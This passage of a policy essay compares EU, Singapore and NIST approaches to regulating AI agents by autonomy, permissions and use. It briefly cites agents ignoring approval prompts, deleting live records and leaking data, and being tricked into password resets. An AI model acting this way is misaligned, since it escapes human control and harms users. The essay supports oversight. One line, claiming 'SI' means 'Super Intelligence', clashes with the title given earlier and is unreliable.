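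Autonomy and reversibility also affect which uses are on the list. When the Commission considers adding a use, Article 7 of the Act requires it to look at how autonomously such systems act and how easily someone can correct or reverse the results. Because the Commission weighs autonomy for a whole type of use, it is harder for a company to lower its product's classification by giving the product a low autonomy level. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their autonomy, risks and context.

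The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk". The designation brings extra duties for the model's developer. But it applies to the model, so it gives little information about what the shop has allowed its own agent to do.

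### What remains unclear for general-purpose agents

A general office agent that can browse, write and send email could do many of the listed tasks. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The provider can therefore either treat the agent as high-risk or exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses throughout its materials. The software may not enforce these exclusions, so a customer could still paste in job applications.

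According to the European Commission, a company can take on the provider's legal duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A shop that used an office agent to rank job applicants, against the provider's instructions, might then have to meet safety requirements for a model it can't inspect. It is unclear how a test based on what the provider intended would apply if nobody chose the high-risk use. For example, a manager might ask an agent to tidy an inbox, and the agent might rank the job applications it finds there.

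The draft sensibly treats linked AI systems, including agents that work together, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. But another paragraph appears to deny exemptions to any system that is part of an agentic system. Taken literally, this could deny an exemption to a tool that only converts files, just because an agent uses it. The final version should clarify whether such tools can be exempt.

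An agent's behaviour can also drift while it is running, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it is unclear when this becomes a "substantial modification" under the Act. The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently comply. It recommends that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Even under a law that regulates agents by their use, a company may therefore need something close to a permission grade to work out which rules apply.

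A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Part of the AI Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| First bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency rules, and wider enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
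| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The shop's agent already has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that an agent that talks only to other machines doesn't have to give this notice. The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

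There is little official guidance on agents. The Commission says that agents are not a separate legal category, that the existing definitions are enough to cover them, and that its views are "only preliminary". EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission's website still describes the high-risk guidelines as a draft. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In November, members of an official advisory forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

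### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's advice is much more specific. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated in May and June, separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. Action-space depends on which tools the agent has, whether they can read or write, and whether they reach outside systems. Autonomy depends on how much the agent's instructions leave to its judgement and how closely people are involved.

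IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in the likelihood of harm, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. It treats access to sensitive data, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, as factors in how severe the harm could be. It counts contact with outside systems towards both likelihood and severity, because outsiders can attack the agent and the agent can leak data to them or disrupt their systems. This division is sensible, though IMDA supports it with company case studies rather than incident rates.

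In one case study, the software company Dayos grades the requests its IT agent receives by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

Dayos describes the automated actions as fully reversible, which is doubtful. Someone who tricked the agent into resetting a colleague's password could copy private files before anybody noticed, and another reset wouldn't undo the copying. A regulator that accepted a company's own reversibility grades could easily miss this.

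For both grades, IMDA prefers enforced limits to instructions. It advises enforcing human approval of OpenClaw's actions through software where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt, as happened with Yue's inbox. It also recommends that no one be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Singapore's framework does not bind companies. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. A customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract, but a requirement for "appropriate" limits would be hard to enforce unless the contract specified figures.

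### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST. The paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can use company systems with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

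Suppose two employees and an agent share one account at the shop, and a wrongful $900 refund is paid from it. The log shows which account was used, but not whether an employee or the agent issued the refund. An investigator could find out if the agent had its own identity, linked to a record of who gave it access. Laws based on autonomy and laws based on permissions both depend on this kind of evidence.

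The project is still at an early stage. Its concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) The page cites agents' growing autonomy as a reason for the project, but doesn't propose autonomy levels or mention reversibility. NCCoE plans to produce a practical guide that companies could choose to follow.

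### How companies could game the categories

Each kind of rule has its own weaknesses, including when people try to get around it.

| | Autonomy | Permissions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary is unclear | Products that change level between tasks | Browsers and command lines | General-purpose agents |
| What an auditor can check | Approval settings and logs | Account rights, by trying to exceed them | Instructions, contracts and advertising |
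| How to game it | Hire a nominal approver | Swap many narrow tools for a broad one | Describe the purpose vaguely |

If a law were stricter for agents that act alone, a shop could avoid the stricter rules by paying someone to approve its agent's refunds at a rate of 300 an hour, or 12 seconds each. Singapore's IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a useful warning sign, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss them, so a regulator could also require companies to test whether reviewers catch bad requests.

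A law based on the number of tools would be even easier to game. A company could replace 40 narrow tools with a single browser, which would reduce the count to 1 while giving its agent access to far more. The law should instead be based on what the agent's accounts and network connection allow it to do.

Companies could also split an agent in two. One half might read strangers' messages and private orders, then pass text to the other half, which can send email. Neither half alone would have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, but an attacker could still use the pair to steal data. The Commission's approach of assessing linked systems together would work well here too.

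A company might also advertise "fully autonomous" hiring to customers while telling a regulator that its agent only organises documents. The Commission deals with this by considering a provider's advertising alongside its technical documents. As another safeguard, the UK's driving law lets companies use certain marketing terms only for authorised automated vehicles, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

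### Reporting incidents

If a law required incident reports only for highly autonomous agents, it would miss a data leak through an assistant like the one in EchoLeak. A law that covered only agents with access to sensitive systems would probably miss the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, and one that covered only the EU's high-risk uses would miss the PocketOS incident. It would be better to base the reporting duty on the harm and require each report to include the agent's autonomy level and permissions. The reporting threshold should also be the same for all agents, unlike the early US thresholds for crashes, which differed between Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles.

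The AI Act's reporting duties instead cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems and, separately, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The request suggests that the Commission isn't yet getting a complete picture from routine reports. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

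### The case for each approach

Autonomy is most useful in law for deciding who is responsible. If a customer approved a $900 flight after seeing the price, it is fair for the customer to pay. The company that supplied the agent has a much weaker case for charging the customer if the agent bought the flight overnight despite a $300 limit. A law could assign responsibility based on whether a person approved the specific action with enough information to judge it. This doesn't require five levels, much as UK law only distinguishes cars that need a user-in-charge from cars that don't.

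The main advantage of permissions is that a regulator can set and test them before anyone gets hurt, and enforced limits still work when a company changes its model. But permission rules are poorly suited to preventing harms such as discrimination, which an agent can cause with very little access.

Regulating by use deals with those harms directly. An agent that reads documents and writes summaries may be harmless in a recipe archive but not in an asylum office, even with the same autonomy and tools. The use also stays the same when a company changes its model or redesigns its software. Use is probably the best basis for deciding which agents need strict rules about fairness, accuracy and appeals.

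But an agent can be dangerous even when its use isn't sensitive, as PocketOS's coding agent was. A law based on use could cover such agents by adding a short permission rule. For example, any agent that can permanently delete other people's records or move their money would need enforced limits and its own identity, whatever its provider says it is for. A car rental company could then ask a supplier like PocketOS to prove that its coding agent can't delete live bookings.
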